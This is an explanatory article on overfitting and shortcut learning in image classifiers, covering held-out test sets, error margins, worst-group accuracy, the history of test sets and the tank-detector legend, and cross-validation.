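# Overfitting in image classifiers and held-out validation as a defence against it

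## What a held-out test can and cannot show

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel", or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which are long formulas with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers collect correctly labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's answers agree with the labels, without anyone writing in a description of a cow.

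A classifier overfits when its agreement with the training labels rests on features of the training pictures that do not hold in new pictures from the same source. The standard defence is to keep some labelled pictures out of training and measure the classifier on them, since a classifier that has merely memorised its training pictures will do badly on others. This defence is easy to apply and works very well against memorising. Its one large weakness is that it can miss shortcuts, which are cues such as the background, the lighting or a hospital's marker that happen to go with the label. If a cue also goes with the label in the held-out pictures, a classifier that relies on it will still score well.

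### Training error

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each point. The network combines these numbers with its weights, layer after layer, to produce a score for each possible label, and it chooses the label with the highest score. Training repeatedly takes a batch of labelled pictures, computes their scores, uses the scores to compute a loss (a number that grows as the score of the correct label falls), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, the training error, which is the share of training pictures that the network gets wrong, is often close to zero.

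The training loop does not specify what the labels mean. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds. The network receives pictures and labels but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird, so it can use any feature that lowers the loss.

Low training error is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on new images. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, compares two students preparing for an exam. One has memorised the answers to every past paper, while the other has a poor memory but picks up patterns and gets about 90% right. If the exam reuses old questions, the first student scores 100%. If the questions are new, she may freeze, while the second student still gets about 90%. *Generalization in Classification*,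 a later chapter of the same book, says that "High accuracy on the training set means nothing," because a classifier can memorise too. As long as no two training pictures are identical, it can store each one with its label and look it up.

*Dive into Deep Learning* explains that if a type of model could not fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to the training data would show that it had found some pattern. Large neural networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so a good fit does not show whether they have found a real pattern.

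### Population error and test error

Developers want to know how a classifier will do on pictures they do not yet have. Write f for the classifier, X for a random picture from the source and Y for its correct label. The population error is the chance that the classifier gets such a picture wrong:

R(f) = P( f(X) ≠ Y )

Nobody can compute this number, because that would take every picture the source could ever yield. The test error is within reach. The developers run the classifier on n held-out pictures x₁ to xₙ, whose correct labels are y₁ to yₙ, and take the share of mistakes:

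r(f) = (1/n) · Σ 1[ f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ ]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Accuracy is one minus the error. The training error uses the same formula on the training pictures, but the weights depend on those pictures, so the training error tends to be too low. The held-out pictures had no influence on the weights, so the test error is right on average for a classifier that stays fixed during the test.

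A held-out test estimates a classifier's error on the population from which the held-out pictures come. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write that the step from a low test error to good results on future pictures from the same distribution "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning". To make the training and held-out pictures alike, developers usually split one collection at random. Often they divide it into three: a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing between models, and a test set for measuring the chosen model. Where pictures are scarce, they may use cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the held-out part.

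The luck of the draw still matters, and its size is easy to work out. The classifier gets each held-out picture right or wrong, as a coin lands heads or tails, and the chance of "right" is the true accuracy p. The share of right answers among n pictures has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and for large n about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth. The usual 95% interval is therefore

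p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

with the observed accuracy standing in for the unknown p. The interval is widest at p = 0.5, and it narrows slowly, since halving it takes four times as many pictures. For a margin of one percentage point in the worst case, Dive into Deep Learning arrives at about 10,000 pictures, or about 15,000 under a stricter bound that does not rely on n being large.

### Memorising and shortcuts

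In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) classify the rules a network may learn by where they fail. An overfitted rule works on the training pictures but fails on held-out pictures from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on pictures that differ systematically from them. The rule the developers intended, such as telling animals apart by their shape, also works on those pictures.

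In a demonstration by Geirhos and colleagues, each picture showed a star or a moon. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple three-layer network then did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had been classifying by position. At least three rules fitted the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing on more pictures of the same kind, however many, could not have shown which rule the network was using. The network's design partly explains why it used position. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

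### Cows and camels

In the standard example of a shortcut in photographs, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave pictures of cows to a commercial classifier. It labelled cows in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore", and no animal. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, added camels and turned the example into a thought experiment. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network lowers its training error with a "simple cheat", classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

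Suppose a collection of pictures has as many cows as camels, and 95% of the animals stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. (*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) uses similar figures in an artificial cow-and-camel problem, where the background fits the animal 95, 97 or 99% of the time.) If the developers hold out 1,000 pictures at random, the test set will contain, on average, 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass.

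Three classifiers label pictures as "cow" or "camel". The memoriser stores every training picture with its label and guesses between the two labels with equal odds for any other picture. The background-reader labels a picture "cow" if the background is grass and "camel" if it is sand. The shape-reader uses the animal's outline and mislabels one picture in ten, whatever the background.

| Accuracy | Training pictures | Random held-out set | Background independent of animal | Background reversed |
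|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Background-reader | 95% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape-reader | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Developers who went by training accuracy would choose the memoriser. Testing on the random held-out set prevents this, because the memoriser falls to chance accuracy there. The background-reader gets the 950 animals on their usual ground right and the other 50 wrong, so it scores 95%, with a margin of 1.4 points (93.6 to 96.4). The shape-reader scores 90%, with a margin of 1.9 points (88.1 to 91.9). The intervals do not overlap, and the chance that an unlucky sample would put the shape-reader ahead is about one in 100,000. The developers therefore rightly reject the memoriser, but then choose the background-reader with great confidence. More held-out pictures would only increase that confidence, since with 100,000 of them the margin around the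 95% shrinks to 0.14 points.

The last two columns describe pictures that the developers did not have. If half of the cows and half of the camels stand on grass, the background carries no information about the animal, and the background-reader's accuracy falls to 50%. If 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, its accuracy falls to 5%.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify reading a held-out score as an estimate of the population error: the held-out data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. The background-reader's test meets all three, so the background-reader will be right 95% of the time on further pictures from this collection. It is the better choice for anyone who will classify only such pictures, and it is more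 accurate than the shape-reader as long as more than 90% of the animals stand on their usual background. The score does not support claims about other collections or about recognising cows in general. For those, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for additional evidence, such as stable scores across related data sets and an argument that the pictures represent the task.

### When a held-out set exposes a cue

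The arithmetic behind the table holds for any cue. Let q be the share of pictures in which the cue agrees with the label, a the classifier's accuracy on those pictures, and b its accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is then q·a + (1 − q)·b. In a second set of pictures, where the share is q′ and nothing else has changed, accuracy is lower by

(q − q′) · (a − b)

The factor a − b measures how heavily the classifier depends on the cue, and q − q′ measures how far the cue's link to the label differs between the two sets. If either is zero, the score stays where it was. A random split makes q and q′ equal, apart from chance, so even total dependence on the cue leaves no trace in the score. **A held-out set exposes a cue only if the cue's link to the label differs there.**

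The formula also covers networks that combine cues, as most real ones do. For example, a classifier might be right on 99% of the animals on their usual background and 60% of the others. It would score 97% on a random split of the cow-and-camel collection, about 80% when the background is independent of the animal, and 62% when the correlation between them is reversed.

This limitation also applies to text classifiers. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection in which text length served as the shortcut, notes that the customary split into 80% training and 20% test data cannot detect a shortcut that is equally present in both parts. Random splitting prevents accidental differences between the parts, but any pattern that runs through the whole collection ends up in all of them. It still has some reputation as a protection against shortcuts, and Won et al.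 (2025), in *SpurBreast*, describe its usual purpose as "to prevent spurious correlations from arising". They deliberately built their own breast-scan data set so that an artificial link between a cue and the diagnosis holds in the training and validation scans but is absent from the test scans.

Arjovsky and colleagues make the stronger claim that shuffling destroys the information needed to identify unreliable cues. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST's creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. The shuffle made a cue that works for some writers but fails for others look like any other cue, though it would have stood out before.

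A held-out test can understate a classifier's error in new places if its pictures come from the same places as the training pictures. Beery and colleagues measured this with photographs from 20 places in the American Southwest, taken by fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on pictures taken at ten of the places on even days, then tested it on pictures from odd days at those ten and on pictures from nine other places. It got 19% of the animals wrong at the places it had trained on and 41% at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar.

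A gap like this shows that the classifier's accuracy depends on something in the pictures that should not matter, but it does not identify what. Background is the obvious candidate, since a fixed camera always records the same scene. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, the error fell to 8% at the familiar places and 20% at the new ones, which was still more than twice as high. Cropping leaves some background in the frame, and the places also differed in camera type, angle and light. Unlike the star-and-moon test, which changed one cue, a new location changes many at once.

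### Shortcuts and intended use

The pixels alone don't show whether a classifier is wrong to use the background, because that depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a shortcut as a model's reliance on such a correlation. If the task were to sort bird photographs by habitat, the water would be the intended signal and relying on the bird's feet would be a shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time on water, for example, so that correlation would survive even perfect sampling. Others come from how someone collected the images, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

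A stricter definition, from statistics, is that a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. It fits badly here, and researchers on image classifiers seldom use it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that the range of the tides predicts how bright the night will be. Neither causes the other, since both depend on the moon, but the link is stable and would work well for prediction. Of the 287 papers they reviewed, 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common objection to a correlation, in 126 papers, was that it fails to hold in new data. Others objected that it was irrelevant to the task (104), that its use does harm (80), or that a human would not use it (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

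Bell and Wang object that researchers who require a cue to hold in new data rarely specify which new data. No cue holds in every conceivable collection, so without that specification every cue would be a shortcut. The developers of the cow-and-camel classifier must decide whether it will need to classify cows on beaches before they can choose the right held-out pictures. Researchers use the word "overfitting" loosely for the same reason. Some apply it to any reliance on a cue that fails at test time, which covers both a classifier that memorises its training pictures and one that relies on backgrounds, even though a random split detects only the memorisation.

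### Worst-group accuracy and AUC

Sometimes the held-out set already contains the pictures that would expose a shortcut, but the average accuracy obscures the errors on them. To find these errors, developers can measure worst-group accuracy. They sort the held-out pictures into groups by both label and suspected cue, measure accuracy in each group, and report the lowest figure. The cow-and-camel collection has four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass. The background-reader is right on every picture in two of these groups and wrong on every picture in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The shape-reader's is 90%. Worst-group accuracy therefore ranks the shape-reader first, although the background-reader had the higher average accuracy on the same 1,000 pictures. This ranking agrees with the rule above, because the cue points to the wrong label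 in the groups with unusual backgrounds.

This method requires someone to suspect the cue and record it for every picture. The informative groups are also the small ones, here 25 pictures each, and a score of 90% on 25 pictures has a margin of error of about 12 points. For a score of 0%, the usual formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) recommends as more accurate for proportions, puts the true figure between 0 and 13%. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the informative groups would be empty.

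Medical studies mostly report another measure, the AUC (area under the curve). If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate but useless. The AUC avoids this problem by measuring how well the classifier ranks patients. It is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the score above which a hospital calls a patient ill. But a high AUC does not rule out a shortcut. If the background-reader's score is 1 for grass and 0 for sand, its AUC for cows is 0.95 on the random split, 0.5 when the background is independent of the animal, and 0.05 when the backgrounds are reversed.

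Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested a real version of this example on chest X-rays. The network had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. They selected training images so that in 95% of them one sex had the fluid and the other did not. The network then had an AUC of 0.79 both on the dataset's standard test set, which did not share the 95% link, and on a test set with no link between sex and fluid. On a test set with the link reversed, its AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

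A network that relied on sex alone would have scored 0.5 on the set without the link, so this one was also using the lungs. When the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis appeared more often in training, the same network scored 0.88 on both the standard set and the set without the link, and 0.84 on the reversed set. The shortcut had therefore lowered its score by about 0.09 even where the score held steady, which a reader could not have known from the 0.79 alone.

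## The first held-out tests and the story of the tank detector, 1959 to 1992

### Highleyman's characters

Researchers first tested picture classifiers on held-out examples when they tried to make machines read handwriting. Around 1960, American telephone operators wrote a ticket for each long-distance call, and clerks copied the tickets onto punch cards for billing. Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, wanted a machine to do the copying. Bill Highleyman, an engineer there, made the problem the subject of his doctoral thesis.

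Highleyman (2017), in *Dr. Bill’s Doctoral Thesis*, recalls building a scanner that turned each hand-printed digit into a grid of 12 by 12 ones and zeros. He collected digits from fifty people and used half of the samples to fit his classifier. For each pair of digits, such as 3 and 8, the classifier computed a weighted sum of the 144 grid values,

a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₄₄x₁₄₄

and the sign of the sum decided between the two. Ten digits form 45 pairs, so he needed 45 such sums. He adjusted the weights little by little to reduce the number of misread digits, then ran the finished classifier on the other half of the samples. It read 73% of them correctly. Bell Labs considered this too poor for commercial use and ended the project.

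Highleyman could have learned very little from training accuracy. If each person wrote each digit once, he had about 50 training samples for each pair of digits and 145 weights to fit to them. With that many weights, a weighted sum can usually separate 50 samples even if they are labelled at random. The test half would have contained about 250 digits, which gives the 73% a margin of error of 5.5 points.

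Highleyman and a colleague, Louis Kamentsky, collected the 26 capital letters and ten digits from each of 50 writers, 1,800 characters in all. They used them to check a recognition method by Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs and reported that they could not reproduce his results. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the punch cards. Bledsoe trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which may have been the first use of separate training and test sets. The program misread about 60% of the test characters. Bledsoe blamed the small size of the collection and suggested that good results might take 1,000 alphabets.

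Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation, a computer maker, then used the same split and misclassified 150 of the 360 test characters, an error of 41.7%. Random guessing among the 36 possible characters would give an error of 97%. Both men tested on the same characters, so the difference between their scores was evidence about their methods and could not have come from differences in the handwriting.

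Bledsoe's split was also stricter than a random one because it held out whole writers, so it tested how well the program read the handwriting of people it had not trained on. If he had shuffled the 1,800 characters, each person's handwriting would have appeared in both the training and test sets, and the program could have scored higher by learning individual habits of slant or size that it would not find in other people's writing. But all the characters had gone through the same scanner, so the test could not have revealed whether the program relied on a cue from the scanner.

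Later in the 1960s, John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart at the Stanford Research Institute reduced the error to 31.7% by first measuring edges in different parts of each character. Their error on digits alone was 12%. People misread 15.7% of the full set of characters, so some of the difficulty lay in the data. The three researchers asked for finer grids and for hundreds or thousands of samples of each character.

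Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage, but probably fewer than twenty circulated. He had left the field by 1963. Benjamin Recht, who later led the ImageNet study, wrote in a thread reposted by Gwern Branwen that Highleyman regarded the project as a failure because the computers of 1959 were inadequate for it.

### The return of test sets

Researchers made some use of shared test sets in the 1960s, but the practice lapsed in the 1970s and became popular only in the late 1980s, according to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Even in the early period, many researchers did without them. Frank Rosenblatt, for example, who invented an early neural network called the perceptron, experimented with artificial pictures of the letters E and X that he had rotated and altered in other ways. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook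 on fairness in machine learning, quotes a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart, which said that researchers with very few samples had often used the same ones to design a classifier and to test it, a mistake known as "testing on the training data". Duda and Hart added that repeatedly refining a classifier against one test set was a less obvious form of the same mistake.

Test sets came back partly because many funders in the mid-1980s thought that AI researchers promised more than they delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, responded by having a standards institute create shared collections of recorded speech and by grading projects on their results. One such collection, TIMIT, appeared on CD-ROM in 1988, already split into training and test sets. Kenneth Church, a language researcher, later recalled that scientists who had objected to being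 tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour. Outside speech research, David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of data sets online in 1987. Researchers adopted it quickly because it let them compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks.

The revival in image classification again began with handwriting, partly at Bell Labs. In *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996*, Law describes how researchers there used thousands of digits collected by the US Postal Service to train and evaluate neural networks. One widely used version of the dataset had 7,291 training digits and 2,007 test digits. The worst-case margin of error with 2,007 digits is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the 360 characters Bledsoe and Chow used.

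The split between training and test digits was more demanding before MNIST's creators shuffled them. About 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and 500 high-school students wrote the test digits, so a classifier was tested on a different population of writers from the one it was trained on.

### The tank detector

In 1992, when held-out tests were becoming routine, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published a story in which a useless classifier passed such a test. In the early days of the perceptron, they wrote, the US Army wanted a network that could find tanks partly hidden among trees. Researchers photographed a wood with and without tanks, and trained a network to tell the two sets of pictures apart. It also did well on pictures from each set that they had kept out of training. To make sure, they took more pictures in the same wood, and the network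 failed completely on these. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows instead of tanks.

The brothers introduced this story as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book the same year, in nearly the same words, but didn't call it a legend. Jeff Kaufman noticed the difference when he looked for the story's source, and described it in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Neither version cites a source. Branwen later collected more than twenty versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that the failure probably never happened.

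Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a real tank detector at the electronics company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. It was a layered network designed to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Each unit in the first layer processed a small patch of the photograph and passed its result to two further layers. They published a paper on the detector in 1964 and reported no failure like the one in the story. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports.

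Their preprocessing also makes the story hard to apply to this network. Before classification, they converted the photographs into outlines with a Laplacian, an operation that compares each point with its neighbours. In its simplest form it replaces the brightness b of a point by

L = b(left) + b(right) + b(above) + b(below) − 4b

If the whole photograph becomes brighter by an amount c, the four neighbours add 4c and the last term subtracts 4c, so L and the resulting outlines do not change. A 1962 report from the same project lists the removal of absolute brightness among the operation's effects, and Branwen doubts that the network could have learned to detect overall brightness.

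However, the Laplacian does not remove shadows, because shadows have edges, and shadows were the cue in the Dreyfus version. Branwen's only evidence against that version is the photographs themselves, which seem to have been taken under similar lighting.

The story probably began with a question from the audience. In a 2013 email to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where someone presented a network trained to detect tanks. Fredkin said at the meeting that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but his email does not mention anyone checking this.

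Branwen suggests that Fredkin heard a talk on the Philco-Ford work, that people repeated his objection until it was reported as a finding, and that the Army's secrecy kept Kanal and Randall from correcting it. This is plausible, but the link between the talk and the Philco-Ford work is a guess. Fredkin did not name the speaker, and he remembered a trained "random net", whereas Kanal and Randall calculated their weights statistically, without iterative training.

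Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a different explanation in 2011. He said the two rolls of film had been developed differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker, and the researchers found this out within hours. He was only reporting the story, and he named no institution or researcher. In the same interview he told a similar story in much more detail, about a cue he had found himself. A friend in Italy had a perceptron that could distinguish scores of Bach's chorales from scores by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the pages and saw that the notes in one bottom corner usually differed between the two groups, and his friend confirmed that the machine was using them.

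Branwen's case rests on this lack of sources and on how much the details vary between versions. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, the photographs are taken from the ground, aircraft or satellites, and the date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War. One man remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. Kaufman adds that nobody who worked on such a project has come forward to correct the story. He had also argued that the project could only have dated from a few years before 1992, when memories were fresh, but withdrew this point in 2017 after a reader showed him the 1964 paper.

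The lack of any mention of a failure is weaker evidence because the Army classified the reports, so a failure could have stayed secret too. Branwen replies that after fifty years some declassified report or later paper should have mentioned it. His argument makes the story as usually told very unlikely, but it doesn't settle whether Fredkin's original suspicion was right.

### Which test exposed the fault

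The versions also disagree about how the researchers discovered their mistake, and so they teach different lessons about held-out tests.

In the Dreyfus version, testing on held-out pictures from the original shoot does not reveal the problem. Later versions by Neil Fraser (1998) and Yudkowsky (2008) include numbers. The researchers have 200 photographs, train the network on half of them, and find that it classifies the other 100 perfectly. When the Pentagon tries it on its own photographs, the network does no better than chance. In Yudkowsky's telling, the researchers set aside the second half to check that the network had not just memorised the training photographs, and the test correctly rules that out.

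As with the cows and camels, a random split could not expose the cue, because the weather matched the label in every picture from the shoot. The network made no errors on 100 pictures, so the Wilson interval puts its true error rate below 4%. That bound would hold for further pictures from the same two days. In a new shoot on a single day, the weather would not vary, so the network would give every picture the same answer. If half of them contained tanks, it would be right half the time.

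Other versions leave out the successful held-out test. In a 1994 chemistry tutorial by Royston Goodacre and colleagues, the network fails on "a new set of pictures". In a 2001 book by Andrew Ilachinski, it does no better than chance on pictures from outside the training set. The weather can explain these failures only if the new pictures came from a different shoot. If they were a random part of the original shoot, a network that had learned the weather would have passed, so failure would point to memorising instead. Without this distinction, a reader could easily conclude that any fresh pictures will expose a shortcut. Branwen makes a similar complaint, that some of the people who tell the story confuse overfitting with a biased collection of pictures.

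A few versions involve no test score. Fredkin and the researchers in Minsky's account compare the pictures. In a 2012 book by Blay Whitby, the researchers discover the fault when the network correctly labels a picture "tank" even though a sand dune hides the tank completely. They realise that it is using the angle of the shadows, which works because the army had its tanks on the range only in the morning.

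### Whether a modern network could make the same mistake

Branwen also argues that the story exaggerates the danger for modern networks, meaning the convolutional networks of about 2017. One reason he gives is that developers often standardise pictures before training, for example by subtracting each picture's average brightness and dividing by the spread of its values. Bright and dim pictures then have the same average, so the network cannot use it to tell them apart. This protection fails if developers instead subtract a single average computed over the whole collection, because that shifts every picture by the same amount and leaves the bright ones brighter than the dim ones.

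He also points to data augmentation, in which developers train the network on copies of the pictures that they have randomly cropped, flipped, recoloured, brightened or darkened, keeping the original labels. If the changes in brightness are large enough, the training set includes both light and dark pictures of tanks, and brightness predicts the label much less well. But darkening a photograph does not remove its shadows or put clouds in a blue sky. Standardisation and augmentation work against cues that the developers thought of beforehand, and in the story nobody had thought of the weather.

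Branwen's other reasons are that convolutional networks respond more to edges than to averages, that most are first trained on a large and varied collection where no single shortcut works for many labels, and that developers can check which parts of a picture influence the answer. Together, these reasons make it unlikely that a network would rely on average brightness alone, but they are less convincing for backgrounds, shadows and stray objects, which have their own edges and shapes.

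Branwen argues more broadly that biased datasets do mislead networks, but that the problem is not especially serious or common. If it were, he says, people would cite real failures instead of repeating a fiction from fifty years ago. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a shortcut that survives the held-out test may go unnoticed. Branwen also expects the problem to limit itself, since a system's mistakes provide new examples for its next round of training, but this requires someone to notice the mistakes and correct the labels.

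His own list of real cases includes one very close to the legend. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph insects of 54 kinds in alcohol, working through one box at a time, with a single kind in each box. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich's advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for", by which he meant the order in which the students took the photographs. Photographing the insects in random order would have broken the link between the bubbles and the kind of insect, which a random split of the finished photographs cannot do.

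Branwen notes that held-out pictures exposed some of the other cases. In a 2017 contest to identify fish in photographs from fishing boats, a network failed on the organisers' validation pictures because it had been predicting the fish from the boat. The link between boat and fish must therefore have been weaker in those pictures than in the training pictures.

Branwen recommends dropping the tank story and teaching from real examples, although these can change in the retelling too. One writer presented a wolf-and-dog classifier as a mistake when its makers had trained it badly on purpose. Better-documented cases now include chest X-ray classifiers that did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

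## Cross-validation and leaking splits, from 1974

Bledsoe tested his character reader on ten of his fifty writers. Ten other writers would have given a somewhat different score, and the program could not train on the 360 characters he kept for the test. Cross-validation eases both problems by using each part of a collection in turn as test data. It estimates error well when the parts are separate. But in image collections, near-copies of one photograph or scans of one patient often end up in several parts, so a classifier that has memorised some of them does well on the others.

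### K-fold cross-validation

The usual form is K-fold cross-validation, where K is a whole number such as 5 or 10:

1. Shuffle the n labelled pictures and divide them into K equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train a classifier from scratch on the other K − 1 folds.
3. Run this classifier on the fold set aside and note which pictures it gets wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds.
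5. Divide the total number of mistakes by n.

If gᵢ is the classifier trained without the fold that contains picture i, the estimate is

CV = (1/n) · Σ 1[ gᵢ(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ ]

With 1,000 pictures and five folds, each classifier trains on 800 pictures and is tested on the other 200, so the final estimate draws on all 1,000. Developers then usually train a final classifier on all 1,000 pictures and use that one. The estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic for this classifier because the five tested ones trained on fewer pictures.

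Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, set out a general form of cross-validation. Researchers had long split samples in two, and he mentions a 1931 educational study that did so at random. Stone worked with the extreme case K = n, known as leave-one-out, in which each test set is a single item. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey had written in 1968 that this "squeezes the data almost dry". Stone's contribution was to use cross-validation both to choose a predictor and to assess the chosen one, while keeping the two tasks separate. He preferred "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

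Two other statisticians, David Allen and Seymour Geisser, arrived at cross-validation independently. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Geisser's 1975 version is equivalent to the K-fold procedure. In *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, Geisser (1975) argued that statisticians spent too much effort on model parameters and should make statements about observable things instead. Cross-validation suits that view because it requires only predictions and outcomes.

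Cross-validation with random folds is no better than a single random split at exposing a shortcut. In the cow-and-camel example, the classifier that relies on the background would score about 95% in every fold.

### What the average estimates

A test on held-out pictures estimates the error of one fixed classifier. Cross-validation averages the errors of K classifiers, none of which is the final classifier the developers will use, so it is less obvious what the result estimates. It could be the error of the final classifier, or the average error of the classifiers the same training procedure would produce from other samples of the same size.

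Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, proved that for linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population better than it estimates the error of the model actually fitted. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, which are the gaps between the fitted line and the data, while the fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients. In the standard linear model with normally distributed noise, residuals and coefficients are statistically independent once the inputs are fixed. So if two teams measure the same inputs and noise in the outcomes happens to leave one with a poor model, that team can't tell from its cross-validation score.

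The theorem covers only least-squares regression, but earlier researchers had noticed that the cross-validation score was only weakly linked to the error of the particular model for other methods too. *Estimating misclassification error* advises against using cross-validation to estimate the error of a particular trained classifier. A researcher comparing training methods needs the average error anyway, but a hospital about to install a particular network needs that network's own error, which is better estimated with a separate test set.

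The margin of error is also harder to work out than for a single test set. The usual formula treats the n results as independent, which can give intervals that are too narrow. Bates and colleagues tested it in a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 measurements per case, of which only four were related to the label. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time.

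The results are not independent, because every picture helps to train the classifiers that face the other folds. Let m be the number of pictures in a fold. The variance of the cross-validation estimate is then

σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n) · ω + ((n − m)/n) · γ

where σ² is the variance of the result on one picture, ω is the covariance between two results in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between two results in different folds. The usual formula keeps only the first term. With 1,000 pictures in five folds, σ² has a weight of 0.001 and γ a weight of 0.8, so even a tiny γ can matter.

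Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula based on the n results can give an unbiased estimate of this variance for every possible source of data. An unbiased formula would have to give the three terms exactly the weights shown above, which add up to 1, but the unknown average error cancels out only if the weights add up to 0. They point out that reshuffling the same pictures into new folds does not solve this problem, because it does not produce an independent second sample.

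Reshuffling does make the estimate steadier. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) repeatedly split data at random, holding out a fifth each time. A common approximation predicts little benefit after about five splits, but in their experiments on tissue scans and text, further splits kept helping beyond that point. In the best case, 20 splits reduced the noise from limited test data as much as a single test set about 11 times the size would. They also cite a survey of reviews covering 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare, fewer than 14% of which reportedly used cross-validation.

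### Choosing the best of many classifiers

Developers usually train several classifiers, with different networks, training speeds and numbers of layers, and keep whichever does best on the held-out pictures. The winner's score is then too high as an estimate of its accuracy on new pictures, because it won partly by luck.

Suppose 100 classifiers guess at random, independently of one another, on 200 pictures with two equally common labels. Each has an expected score of 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 points. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best of the 100 classifiers should score about

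50% + 2.5 × 3.5% ≈ 59%

The guesser with the best score will score 50% again on new pictures. With 2,000 pictures instead of 200, the best score would be about 53%. Real candidates tend to make similar mistakes, so the gain is smaller than for independent guessers, but small collections and long lists of candidates, which both increase it, are common. Teams that share one public test set for years face the same problem on a larger scale.

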